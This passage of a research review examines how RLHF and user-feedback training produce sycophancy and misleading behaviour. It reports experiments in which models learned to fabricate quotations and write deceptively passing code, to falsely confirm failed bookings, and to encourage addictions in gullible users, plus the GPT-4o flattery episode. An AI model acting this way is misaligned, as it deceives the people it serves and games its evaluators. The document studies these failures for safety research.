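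Cheng (2026) goes further in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, arguing that no amount of comparison data can eliminate sycophancy. Asking raters which answer is better reduces many considerations to a single choice, Cheng argues, and that choice still reflects agreement with the user, a surface feature. Cheng proposes that raters instead report what is wrong with an answer, because errors are easier to list and verify than everything that makes an answer good. The paper presents no experiments.

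Cheng is right that more of the same comparisons would not help, since they only make the estimate of B more precise. But the stronger claim conflicts with the theorem Cheng cites for it. When raters prefer corrections, B is negative, and training on their comparisons makes the model less sycophantic, at least under weak pressure. Asking raters to report errors doesn't remove the underlying weakness either, because a rater who shares the user's misconception will report the correction as the mistake.

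### Reward gaps in public reward models

To see how common positive gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from a sycophancy benchmark that draws on datasets such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted being unsure. In others the user challenged the assistant's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, the researchers had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with public reward models.

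The questions have known answers, but the reward models gave wrong answers that agreed with the user a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the assistant, and similar across datasets and reward models.

The researchers then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N sampling with an ordinary instruction-tuned model. As N grew, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative gap, as the theory predicts.

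One weakness of the first experiment is that its answers were written under instructions, whereas the theorem concerns the answers a base policy gives without them. A model told to endorse an error may do so more bluntly or with worse arguments, and the reward model's scores could reflect those differences. The second experiment partly addresses this objection, because the gaps measured on one model's instructed answers predicted what happened to another model's freely sampled answers, at least in sign. It is unknown whether they also predicted the size of the effect.

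The share of prompts with a positive gap does not determine whether sycophancy rises overall, because the sizes of the gaps also matter. Suppose the gap is +1 on 35% of prompts and −1 on the rest, with initial agreement at 20%. At β = 1, agreement rises to 40% on the first group and falls to 8% on the second, so the average falls slightly, to 19.6%. If the negative gaps are −0.5 instead, the average rises to 22.7%. Shapira and colleagues also found that a checkpoint trained with RLHF was more sycophantic across all prompts than the model before that training. This suggests that the positive gaps outweighed the negative ones, but many other things can change between two checkpoints.

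The experiments begin with finished reward models, so they don't show that raters' choices created the gaps. They also test only the direction of change. A stricter test would use the log-odds formula to predict its size. One could sample answers from a base policy, calculate log(m₁ / m₀) from their rewards, train at a known β, and compare the predicted shift in agreement with the actual shift.

### Sycophancy from a reward for correct answers

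A model can become sycophantic even when the reward is unbiased. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompts included a hint, such as that another person had suggested option D. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The hint was right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the training run.

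They then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong hints. For each question, they compared how often a model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it and when the hint suggested a different wrong answer. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. The difference stayed near zero for models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, and for models trained without hints. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random guess, so models had nothing to gain from following it.

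This result shows a limit of the formal model by Shapira and colleagues. Following a wrong hint never earned a reward, so the reward gap on those questions could not be positive. The formula for the optimal policy treats each prompt separately, so it would never predict a rise in agreement on them. But a real language model uses the same parameters for all prompts. This one apparently learned that following hints earns rewards on average, which was presumably easier for such a small model than learning to multiply, and so it also followed wrong hints.

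This may not count as sycophancy. Relying on a source that is right three times out of four is sensible for a model that can't do the arithmetic, and under the tests described earlier, agreement is sycophantic only if the model would otherwise have answered correctly. Still, most people are right about most of what they tell an assistant, so even a reward for accuracy alone may teach a model to defer to users in the same way.

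Soubki and colleagues describe the change with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to track how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. For a trait that one can read off the answer itself, each training update changes the average by

Cov(ω, trait), where ω = an answer's new probability / its old probability

Theorem 1 is the special case in which a single update reaches the optimal policy, so that ω = e^(β · r) / Z. In the hint experiment, the estimate from the general equation differed from the measured change by less than 0.033 at the end of training, averaged over three runs. The general equation is an identity, so the close match mainly confirms that the researchers sampled enough answers. They call their method accounting rather than forecasting because ω is known only after the update. Theorem 1 needs only the base policy and the reward,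 so it can be used in advance, but it assumes that training reaches the optimum separately on every prompt.

Other researchers are trying to make such predictions for real training runs. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) describes a method for cases where a developer edits the reward model partway through training. The method uses how features of the answers vary together to predict how each will shift over the next few hundred steps. For instance, a higher reward for formatting may also produce longer answers, because formatted answers tend to be long. Rewarding warmth or fluency could likewise increase sycophancy if answers that agree with the user also tend to be warmer or more fluent.

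Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that diverse training is one such pressure. If the training is diverse enough, reasoning about how to earn a reward can come to dominate in the model even if it is very rare at the start. Diverse training might favor agreeing with the user in the same way, since agreement requires no knowledge of the subject and works equally well in a conversation about tax law, a poem or a quarrel with a sister.

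## Arguments about a story the judge has not read: a disputed experiment

The formal models describe what training on flawed judgments rewards, but they can't show whether real people end up misled. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 45 paid human judges. The judges approved the models' answers more often after the models were trained, although the answers were hardly more accurate. Researchers often cite this as proof that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Another team then found in the code that, in one of the two tasks, the reward model had never seen the text that the questions were about.

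### Correctness, approval and training reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish three ways to score an answer. *Correctness* is whether the answer is right. *Human approval* is whether a person with limited time believes it is right. *Training reward* is the automatic score used in place of human approval during training. Correctness corresponds to what Lang and colleagues call the true return, and human approval corresponds to what they call the apparent return.

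The hypothesis was that the training reward has the same weaknesses as human judgment, so a model that learns to exploit the reward will also persuade people. This requires more than ordinary reward hacking, because the model never receives feedback from the people who later judge it.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and take about 15 minutes to read. The researchers kept two options per question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose one and argue for it. The researchers tried two reward models, a task-specific one trained on 8,525 human judgments of such arguments and a general one trained on 38,716 votes in Chatbot Arena.

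The second task used APPS, a collection of programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of a problem's tests (34 on average). The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they first watched how people check code. People mostly wrote simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests during training. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). Correctness correlated with people's verdicts less strongly, at 0.49.

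The base policies were Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming, each already fine-tuned on sample answers. After the reward training, 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They had three minutes per question and could see the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The judges didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after the reward training, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

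### Higher approval, worse judgments

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups. The error rate is the share of all verdicts that were wrong, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that judges approved. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Their sampling procedure implies around 100 such questions per setup.

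With the task-specific reward, the judges ended up less accurate than a coin flip. If the share of correct answers stayed exactly the same, the changes in approval and error rate imply that the share of answers that were wrong but accepted rose by about 11 points, and the share that were right but rejected rose by about 5. Some of those rejections may only reflect indecision, because "unsure" counted as a rejection. With the general reward, wrong acceptances rose by about 8 points and wrong rejections fell by 1. In programming, wrong acceptances account for the entire increase in errors. All three setups therefore show deceptive inflation relative to the base policy.

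The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of the individual judges in the two reading setups and for 90% in programming, so a few gullible judges don't explain the result. Reduced effort doesn't explain it either, because the judges used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540).

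As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness and had people judge answers to 160 of the same questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose far less than under the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the larger rise.

### How the wrong answers convinced people

The reading model made up evidence even before the reward training, but often badly. Judges described some of its early quotations as nonsense or as support for the other option. After training, its fabrications were more convincing. In one case, it argued for a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the judge cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model also defended one option consistently, whereas the earlier version sometimes switched sides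 partway through an argument. The trained model's reasoning errors were also harder to spot.

The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that passed all three to five of a judge's own tests, while incorrect programs from the earlier version typically failed the first test. The trained model's code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, and it contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. For one problem, the earlier program passed 58.1% of the official tests and the later one only 32.6%. The judge found the mistake in the earlier program by reading it. The later program was too convoluted to follow, so the judge wrote three tests, all of which it passed.

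Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the incorrect programs with a probe on the model's internal representations, but it did little better than chance. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write such code after a trigger. Wen and colleagues conclude that misleading behavior that arises by itself may differ from the planted kind. A simpler explanation is that the sleeper agent had learned when to write bad code, while the other model may have had no internal signal that its programs were wrong.

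### What the code left out

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, had planned to extend the experiment to AI feedback. They first reran the general-reward version of the reading task and found that, as in the original, the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly.

But their trained models each favored one letter, either A or B, giving it in about 98% of answers. Even the original team's model before reward training chose B 88.5% of the time. This made Chandna and colleagues suspicious, so they went through the code.

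They found that the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still settled the question. GPT-4o answered no in 86–88% of cases. It seems a reasonable judge of this, since it answered 92–95% of the questions correctly when it had the full story.

Both the task-specific and the general reward model received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, not the story. Without the story, a reward model can favor arguments that sound right, but it cannot distinguish a real quotation from an invented one.

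Leaving the story out of the reward model's input is an extreme form of partial observability. Shortening it in the policy's input is a separate problem, because it prevents the policy from doing the task however good the evaluator is. If the policy answered perfectly whenever its excerpt was sufficient and guessed otherwise, it would get about 56% right, and even an evaluator who knew the whole story could hardly have trained it to do better. The control that rewarded correctness has the same limitation. It shows that the training code could raise correctness, but not that the policy had a fair chance of learning to answer most of the questions.

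Chandna and colleagues write that the original paper mentions neither the shortened stories nor the missing ones. This is a little too harsh, because an appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the passage. But the table also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, and the paper never discusses either choice, so only a very attentive reader could have worked out what had happened.

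### The rerun with full stories

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama-3.1-8B, which can take in much longer texts. They also asked the policy to reason before choosing an answer and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%. The training reward also rose.

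Some of the improvement may come from learning the answer format. The training curve starts at 36%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, and some early responses hit the length limit before reaching an answer. But a model that was guessing would not reach 72% through better formatting alone.

To find out which change mattered, the researchers kept the new model and prompts but removed the stories, which restored both of the original flaws. Accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the gain had come from access to the stories, as one would expect on a reading test.

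However, accuracy did not fall in this run either. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as a rise in training reward with a fall in correctness, so by their definition it had already disappeared while both flaws were still present. This conflicts with their statement that the reward hacking in the original simulation was "entirely due to" these two flaws. The newer model or the new prompts must have contributed, but Chandna and colleagues did not test these separately. They interpret the result as a sign that the original finding is fragile.

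The original claim also doesn't depend on accuracy falling, since Wen and colleagues reported that approval rose while correctness stayed about the same. A model whose accuracy stayed near chance could still have learned to argue more persuasively, but no person read its arguments in the rerun.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the experiment with the task-specific reward model or the training on programming problems. Each run needed eight high-end graphics processors for about three days, and they had an academic budget. They argue that a model has to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people, so the human result should disappear along with the simulated one. They also see no reason the task-specific reward model would avoid the problem, since it was not given the story either.

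The repaired setup may instead make the evaluator's job too easy. Its reward model receives the whole story every time, and its instructions describe a system that marks which quotations occur in the text. That removes the benefit of inventing quotations, which was one of the main tactics in the original experiment. Few annotators work under such good conditions. The rerun shows that training can go well when the evaluator has the facts, but it does not measure how much goes wrong when the evaluator has only three minutes to read the story.

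For programming, Chandna and colleagues only inspected the data and settings. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. They suggest the limit may have encouraged dense code, which would explain part of the loss of readability. But they would be somewhat surprised if these issues accounted for most of the effect in programming.

### The original team's reply

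A version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025 includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They describe their experiment as a model organism, in which researchers create the conditions for a problem to study it. They say they built flaws into the reward on purpose but did not intend the model to deceive people, and that they did not prompt it to deceive, train it on examples of deception or explicitly reward deception. They argue that if every exploitable reward counted as a deliberate attempt to produce misbehavior, ordinary preference models would count too.

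They also defend the setup as realistic because popular training software often shortens long inputs, and although the leading labs may afford training on long texts, many other companies can't. They left the story out of the task-specific reward model's input to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article.

Their own data give this last argument some support. Even before the reward training, judges who had the story and three minutes were wrong 41–43% of the time, which is not much better than guessing. But a person in a hurry can still search the passage for a quotation, so inventing one carries some risk, whereas it carried none with the reward model. The human judgments used to train the task-specific reward model also came from an earlier debate experiment, which had no time limit and, as Chandna and colleagues point out, used a tool to check quotations.

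The defense of the shortened stories is weaker. A company that could afford only short inputs would presumably train on questions that can be answered from them. If most of the questions can't be, the model learns to bluff, and a developer who noticed this would fix it.

The dispute about intent is partly about what "unintended" means. The word seems fair because nobody asked the model to mislead anyone. But the original paper also calls its setup "a standard RLHF pipeline" and contrasts it with earlier work that used rewards designed to be hacked. A reader of that description would not expect a reward model that has no access to the text. The reply concedes that intentionality is a spectrum and that people may disagree about what counts as intentional.

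### What the experiment still supports

The human results from the reading task are still valid measurements. When the reward cannot depend on the truth and the policy usually can't find it, training produces wrong arguments that are more convincing to people. This is roughly what one would expect from Theorem 4.5 of Lang and colleagues, but the theorem does not cover whether the effect carries over from a reward model to a different evaluator. In this experiment it did, as people approved more of the wrong answers even though they had the passage in front of them and earned more for being right.

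The reading task is weak evidence about ordinary training, where the reward model usually sees the same prompt and documents as the annotator. We also can't tell from it how much each flaw contributed, because the code always had both. The most informative missing experiment would give the full story to the policy but not to the reward model. The policy could then often find the right answer, and the experiment would test whether it still does so when the reward depends only on the argument.

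The programming result holds up better against the critique. The policy saw most problem descriptions in full, and the reward resembled the way people check programs. But the researchers wrote the reward rule themselves, so no human feedback went into it directly. Part of the rise in false positives also requires no skill at persuasion, because a program that passes the two easiest official tests will probably pass the simple tests that a judge thinks of. That is still a problem for anyone who relies on such tests.

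Chandna and colleagues agree that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead. They say this has already happened in deployed products, through training on users' ratings rather than annotators' judgments. But they object that this experiment doesn't show whether, or how strongly, ordinary training on annotator feedback has the same effect.

### Later evidence, mostly from AI judges

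As of December 2026, no one appears to have repeated the human study with its flaws repaired. The closest comparison with people is a slightly older study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which trained a model to write wrong solutions to grade-school math problems that a smaller model would accept. As training went on, people with limited time also became worse at judging these solutions. This supports the idea that what fools a weak automatic evaluator tends to fool people too. But the researchers rewarded the model for being both wrong and convincing, so the experiment can't show that models learn to fool people by accident.

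Something similar happens when the reward is persuasion itself. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models for changing the beliefs of simulated listeners. Against stubborn listeners, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. A reward model that can't see the story is in much the same position as these listeners, since it too must judge from the argument alone.

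Several experiments from 2026 gave an AI judge the whole problem but no answer key. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small model on its own verdicts about its answers to math problems, in a format that left it little room to reason. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge did not become more lenient. So a judge can be fooled even when no facts are missing. The gap between acceptance and accuracy was much smaller when the model could reason step by step and already got most problems right. It also nearly disappeared when the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the model's, which reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1%.

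Better judges are harder to fool, but they can still be fooled. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained a model with half a billion parameters against judges of different sizes. With a judge of 3 billion parameters, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a judge of 7 billion parameters from the same family, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy stayed at 33%. Wang also tested whether the model could learn from a perfect reward. It showed no detectable improvement in 150 steps, whereas a larger model gained 5 points, so we can't blame the judge for the smaller model's lack of progress. The reading experiment also raises the question of whether its model could have learned from a perfect reward, and the shortened stories make this hard to determine.

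Training against a weaker judge can also help before it does harm. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style math, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. Accuracy rose to about 73%, then fell while the reward kept rising. When a second copy of the model criticized each solution before the judge decided, accuracy peaked at about 75% and stayed high for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77%.

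These judges saw everything relevant but couldn't always check it, like the chess player in Emmons's example whose opponent looks further ahead. They may also have different blind spots from people. For a developer without an answer key, the most troublesome finding is probably the peak in accuracy in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, because the reward looks just as good after accuracy has started to fall.

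## Training on users' ratings: simulated users and GPT-4o

Users' ratings cost a developer almost nothing to collect, and they come from the people the product has to please. The risk is that an assistant can often infer from a conversation what its evaluator wants to hear. The reading and programming experiments could not show this risk because their models had no information about the people who would judge them.

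In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chat models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The models learned to lie about failed bookings and to encourage addictions. When only a few users rewarded such encouragement, the models learned to encourage only those users.

### How the training loop works

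The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already gone through safety training. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 128,000 opening situations, and then repeated four steps:

1. The current model talks to simulated users for one or two turns.
2. A second language model plays the user and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The sixteenth of the conversations with the best ratings counts as thumbs-up, and the sixteenth with the worst as thumbs-down. The rest drop out.
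4. A training method called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) makes replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. The updated model starts the next round.

KTO suits this kind of feedback because it does not need two answers to the same prompt, which users rarely get to compare. The researchers trained until the ratings leveled off, then studied the version with the highest ratings because a developer would probably choose that version too.

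Each round starts from the model that the previous round produced, so small changes accumulate. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, although it could first arise only through random sampling of the model's replies.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | to encourage the habit |
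| Booking | wants a ticket, table or room, but the booking tool fails | to hide the failure |
| Action advice | is unsure whether to try something harmful | to leave out the risks, so that the user tries it |
| Political questions | reveals a political opinion | to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Before training, the model rarely did any of this, though it sometimes gave bad advice and fairly often agreed with users' political views. Williams and colleagues saw similar changes in three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

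### A booking that never went through

In one of the booking conversations, a user wants three tickets to *Hamilton* for their parents' anniversary. The assistant asks for the date and place, then calls the booking tool, which returns a database error. The user sees neither the call nor the error.

Simulated users tended to rate the assistant poorly when it mentioned the error. After training, the assistant usually claimed instead that the booking had succeeded, questioned whether the user should book at all, or acted as if it had not yet tried to book, for example by asking for more information.

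An assistant that gives the false confirmation meets both conditions for deceptive inflation relative to one that reports the error. Its apparent return J_obs and its average overestimation error E+ are both higher. The tool always fails here, so neither assistant gets anyone a ticket.

1. The user cannot tell a good outcome from a bad one. A message that confirms three tickets looks the same whether or not the tickets exist.
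2. The apparent return rises, because users who believe they have tickets give better ratings than users who have just read about an error.
3. The overestimation error rises too. The honest report gives the user nothing to overrate, while the false one earns a rating for tickets that don't exist.

Suppose the honest report is worth 3 points and looks worth 3, while the false confirmation looks worth 9 but is worth 1, because the family will turn up at the theater without tickets. Switching from the honest report to the false confirmation raises J_obs by 6 and lowers J by 2. E+ rises from 0 to 8, as the accounting rule of Lang and colleagues requires.

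Williams and colleagues measured only the apparent return, not how good the conversations were for a user who knew everything. They could have shown the tool's error to the same simulated user and asked for a second rating. The difference between the two ratings would have directly estimated the overestimation error.

When the assistant asks for more information, the user can't tell whether it has failed or has not started yet, as with the silent log in the CUDA example. The second explanation makes the assistant look much better.

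Talking the user out of booking is harder to classify. In one example, the assistant asks whether the user really wants to go to New York in this weather. A user who drops the trip may be satisfied, but only because they think the advice was about the weather. That is still deceptive inflation if they would have rated the conversation lower after learning about the error. But the assistant may also have changed what the user wants, which the definition can't handle because it assumes that an outcome's value to the user stays fixed.

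The setup may have encouraged the evasions, because the error message also included an instruction not to suggest buying tickets after an error. An honest assistant could therefore offer little besides bad news, and discouraging the purchase was at least consistent with the instruction. An assistant that could suggest another website might have received decent ratings without hiding anything.

### What a filter removes and what it leaves

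An obvious safeguard is to check the conversations before training on them. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read each one and removed those in which the assistant behaved harmfully. In the booking task, they helped this filter by showing it the tool's error and giving it instructions that listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception.

The filter stopped the model from learning to lie about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. A user who turns up without a ticket will discover the lie, but one who stays at home may never realize that anything was wrong. As with a penalty based on an imperfect detector of agreement, the bad behavior that remains after training is mostly the kind the filter misses.

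The researchers tried four versions of the filter. One used a general instruction, one used a list of principles, and one scored harm from 1 to 5 and removed anything above 2. The fourth kept the rejected conversations and used them as thumbs-down examples. No version was clearly better than the others.

The filters failed for different reasons in different settings. In the booking and advice tasks, they missed many problematic conversations. In therapy talk and political questions, they caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the remaining borderline ones. A more accurate filter might catch the conversations missed in the booking and advice tasks, but it's less clear what would keep the model from learning harmful behavior from borderline conversations.

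Cursor, which makes software for programmers, describes a similar problem with Composer, a coding agent it trains on interactions with real users. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting these calls as negative examples. At one point, Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, like the booking assistant that asks for more information.

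Williams and colleagues also tried to preserve the original model's good behavior by mixing standard safety data into every round of training. This did little to preserve it in therapy talk, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples.

### Two users in a hundred

Most people who ask a chatbot for help with an addiction presumably don't want it to encourage the addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy users into two groups. The "gameable" users gave good ratings to replies that encouraged the habit, and their profiles suggested they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. The others rewarded sound advice, and their profiles described them as independent.

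Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers saw little sign that the effect would disappear at lower percentages.

A mention of gullibility in the profile sounds like an invitation, but the model did not need one. In follow-up experiments, half of the users were gameable and the clues were different:

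- In one version, the groups differed only in their favorite color. The model learned to encourage users who liked red, and it learned this faster than with the original profiles. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful.
- In another, the profiles were gone and the users' messages gave only faint hints. The model struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but had no trouble after two.
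- In a third, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could only learn from how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully with 75% of the gameable users and 20% of the others.

The researchers did not combine the two difficulties, so it is unknown whether the model could find 2% of users from faint hints.

Targeting follows from the formal model of Shapira and colleagues, which treats each prompt separately. If the prompt includes a description of the user, the best policy agrees with users who reward agreement and corrects those who reward correction, regardless of what users reward on average.

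Selecting conversations with extreme ratings may also help explain why so few users were enough. If the training loop ranks all conversations together, as the paper's pseudocode does, only 6.25% of them become positive examples. A group that makes up 2% of users but gives the highest ratings could then supply almost a third of those examples. Real ratings are also sparse, so enthusiastic raters could have a similar influence on a deployed assistant.

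Williams and colleagues note that paid annotators are harder to target because the model usually has no information about them, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. The exception is an annotator who chats with the model and rates its replies during the conversation.

The researchers also had one of the trained models write out its reasoning before replying, and it nearly always justified harmful advice as being good for the user. With one user who had been off methamphetamine for three days, it wrote that validating his beliefs would keep him coming back to therapy, and then recommended a small dose. A model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it arrives at an answer, so what looks like a plan to manipulate may not be one, but the definition of deceptive inflation doesn't require a plan.

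### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues ran the trained models through two existing sycophancy tests and a test for toxic language. The first sycophancy test consists of quiz questions, sometimes with a remark about what the user thinks the answer is. The second consists of requests for feedback on arguments, poems and solutions to math problems, sometimes with a remark that the user likes the work or wrote it.

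In many cases, the scores barely differed from the original model's, even when every user in training was gameable. When 2% of users were gameable, there was no difference. The safety data made the scores more misleading, because it improved them without making the therapy model much less harmful.

The tests did not detect the behavior because they did not include the situations where it occurred. A quiz question, for example, contains no sign that the user would welcome encouragement to gamble. The behavior did carry over from the training conversations to new topics, and sometimes to other settings. A model trained only on action advice consistently lied about bookings.

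Larger tests of the same kind would not help much. If a model misbehaves in every conversation with 2% of users and never with anyone else, its average rate of misbehavior is only 2%. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations like those in the training data, but outsiders usually can't do this.

### Users built to be exploitable

All of these users were language models, mostly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the researchers wrote the instructions for how they should react. The booking tool failed every time, and users who followed harmful advice always had a good experience afterward. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of this is unrealistic. The assistants were also much smaller than most deployed ones, and the conversations were short. When the researchers tried conversations of up to 10 turns, training became unstable and did not increase the harm.

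They argue that this matters less than it seems, because the targeting result requires only that a small minority of real users reward bad behavior. This is a reasonable argument that the problem could occur. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to identify and exploit such users, but it doesn't show how many there are, how they use the rating buttons, or whether ordinary mixtures of rewards would limit the behavior. Answering those questions requires ratings from real people.

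### Hearts and thumbs from real users

Meta ran such an experiment on its Meta AI chatbot. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a message with a heart. Users do this for about one message in a thousand. The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on the predicted hearts. Users sent each version at least a million prompts.

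| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | about −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | about −16% | 2.8% |

The rate at which users gave hearts increased most in conversations about role-play, relationships and companionship. The models became more cheerful, and the versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had typed gibberish.

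The goodbyes illustrate the covariance formula. In the training data, messages with the word "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. Training therefore made such messages more common, although users probably did not want to hear goodbye more often. Users tended to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, which is also when people say goodbye.

Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy or the accuracy of the answers, but they found that their reward model was bad at telling factual from non-factual responses, and they considered it useful only for tone and style. A reward like this can't limit false agreement, so another part of the training has to do that.

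Thumbs-up ratings have the same problem with timing. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and friendly closing remarks are common. They also tended to rate the final answer rather than an early clarifying question, so a model trained on their ratings favored long answers over clarifying questions.

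Nie and colleagues concluded that predicted thumbs ratings were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They kept the predictions as an additional score for choosing which of several answers to train on. This still selects for what users like, but more weakly.

These findings complicate the distinction between feedback that is flawed because the evaluator missed something and feedback that is flawed because the evaluator likes flattery. A flattering goodbye can earn a high reward without either flaw, because the evaluator may be rating the whole conversation while the developer treats the rating as a judgment of that one message.

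*Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of thumbs ratings for Claude, has the same ambiguity. Users gave a higher share of thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them than to ordinary conversations. This fits the worry that users reward what harms them, but each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

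### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model praised everything. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that it said a café for soggy cereal had potential. OpenAI wrote that the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's system prompt on the night of April 27 and began restoring an earlier version of the model the next day.

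OpenAI published two postmortems. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from April 29, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, from May 2, gave more detail about the rewards. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of the changes added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

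OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback sometimes favors more agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

A small change in weights can have a large effect of this kind. As an invented example, suppose the primary signal scores a correction 1 point above an agreeing answer, while the thumbs signal scores the agreeing answer 2 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the correction's combined reward is 0.4 higher. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the agreeing answer's is 0.2 higher. If the base policy agrees 20% of the time and β = 5, the first mixture lowers agreement to 3% and the second raises it to 40%. A signal that is harmless at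 a low weight could therefore change the model's behavior at a higher one, even if users rate answers the same way.

### What the tests missed

OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, as did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were not explicitly testing for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for it. The company launched the update because users had liked it.

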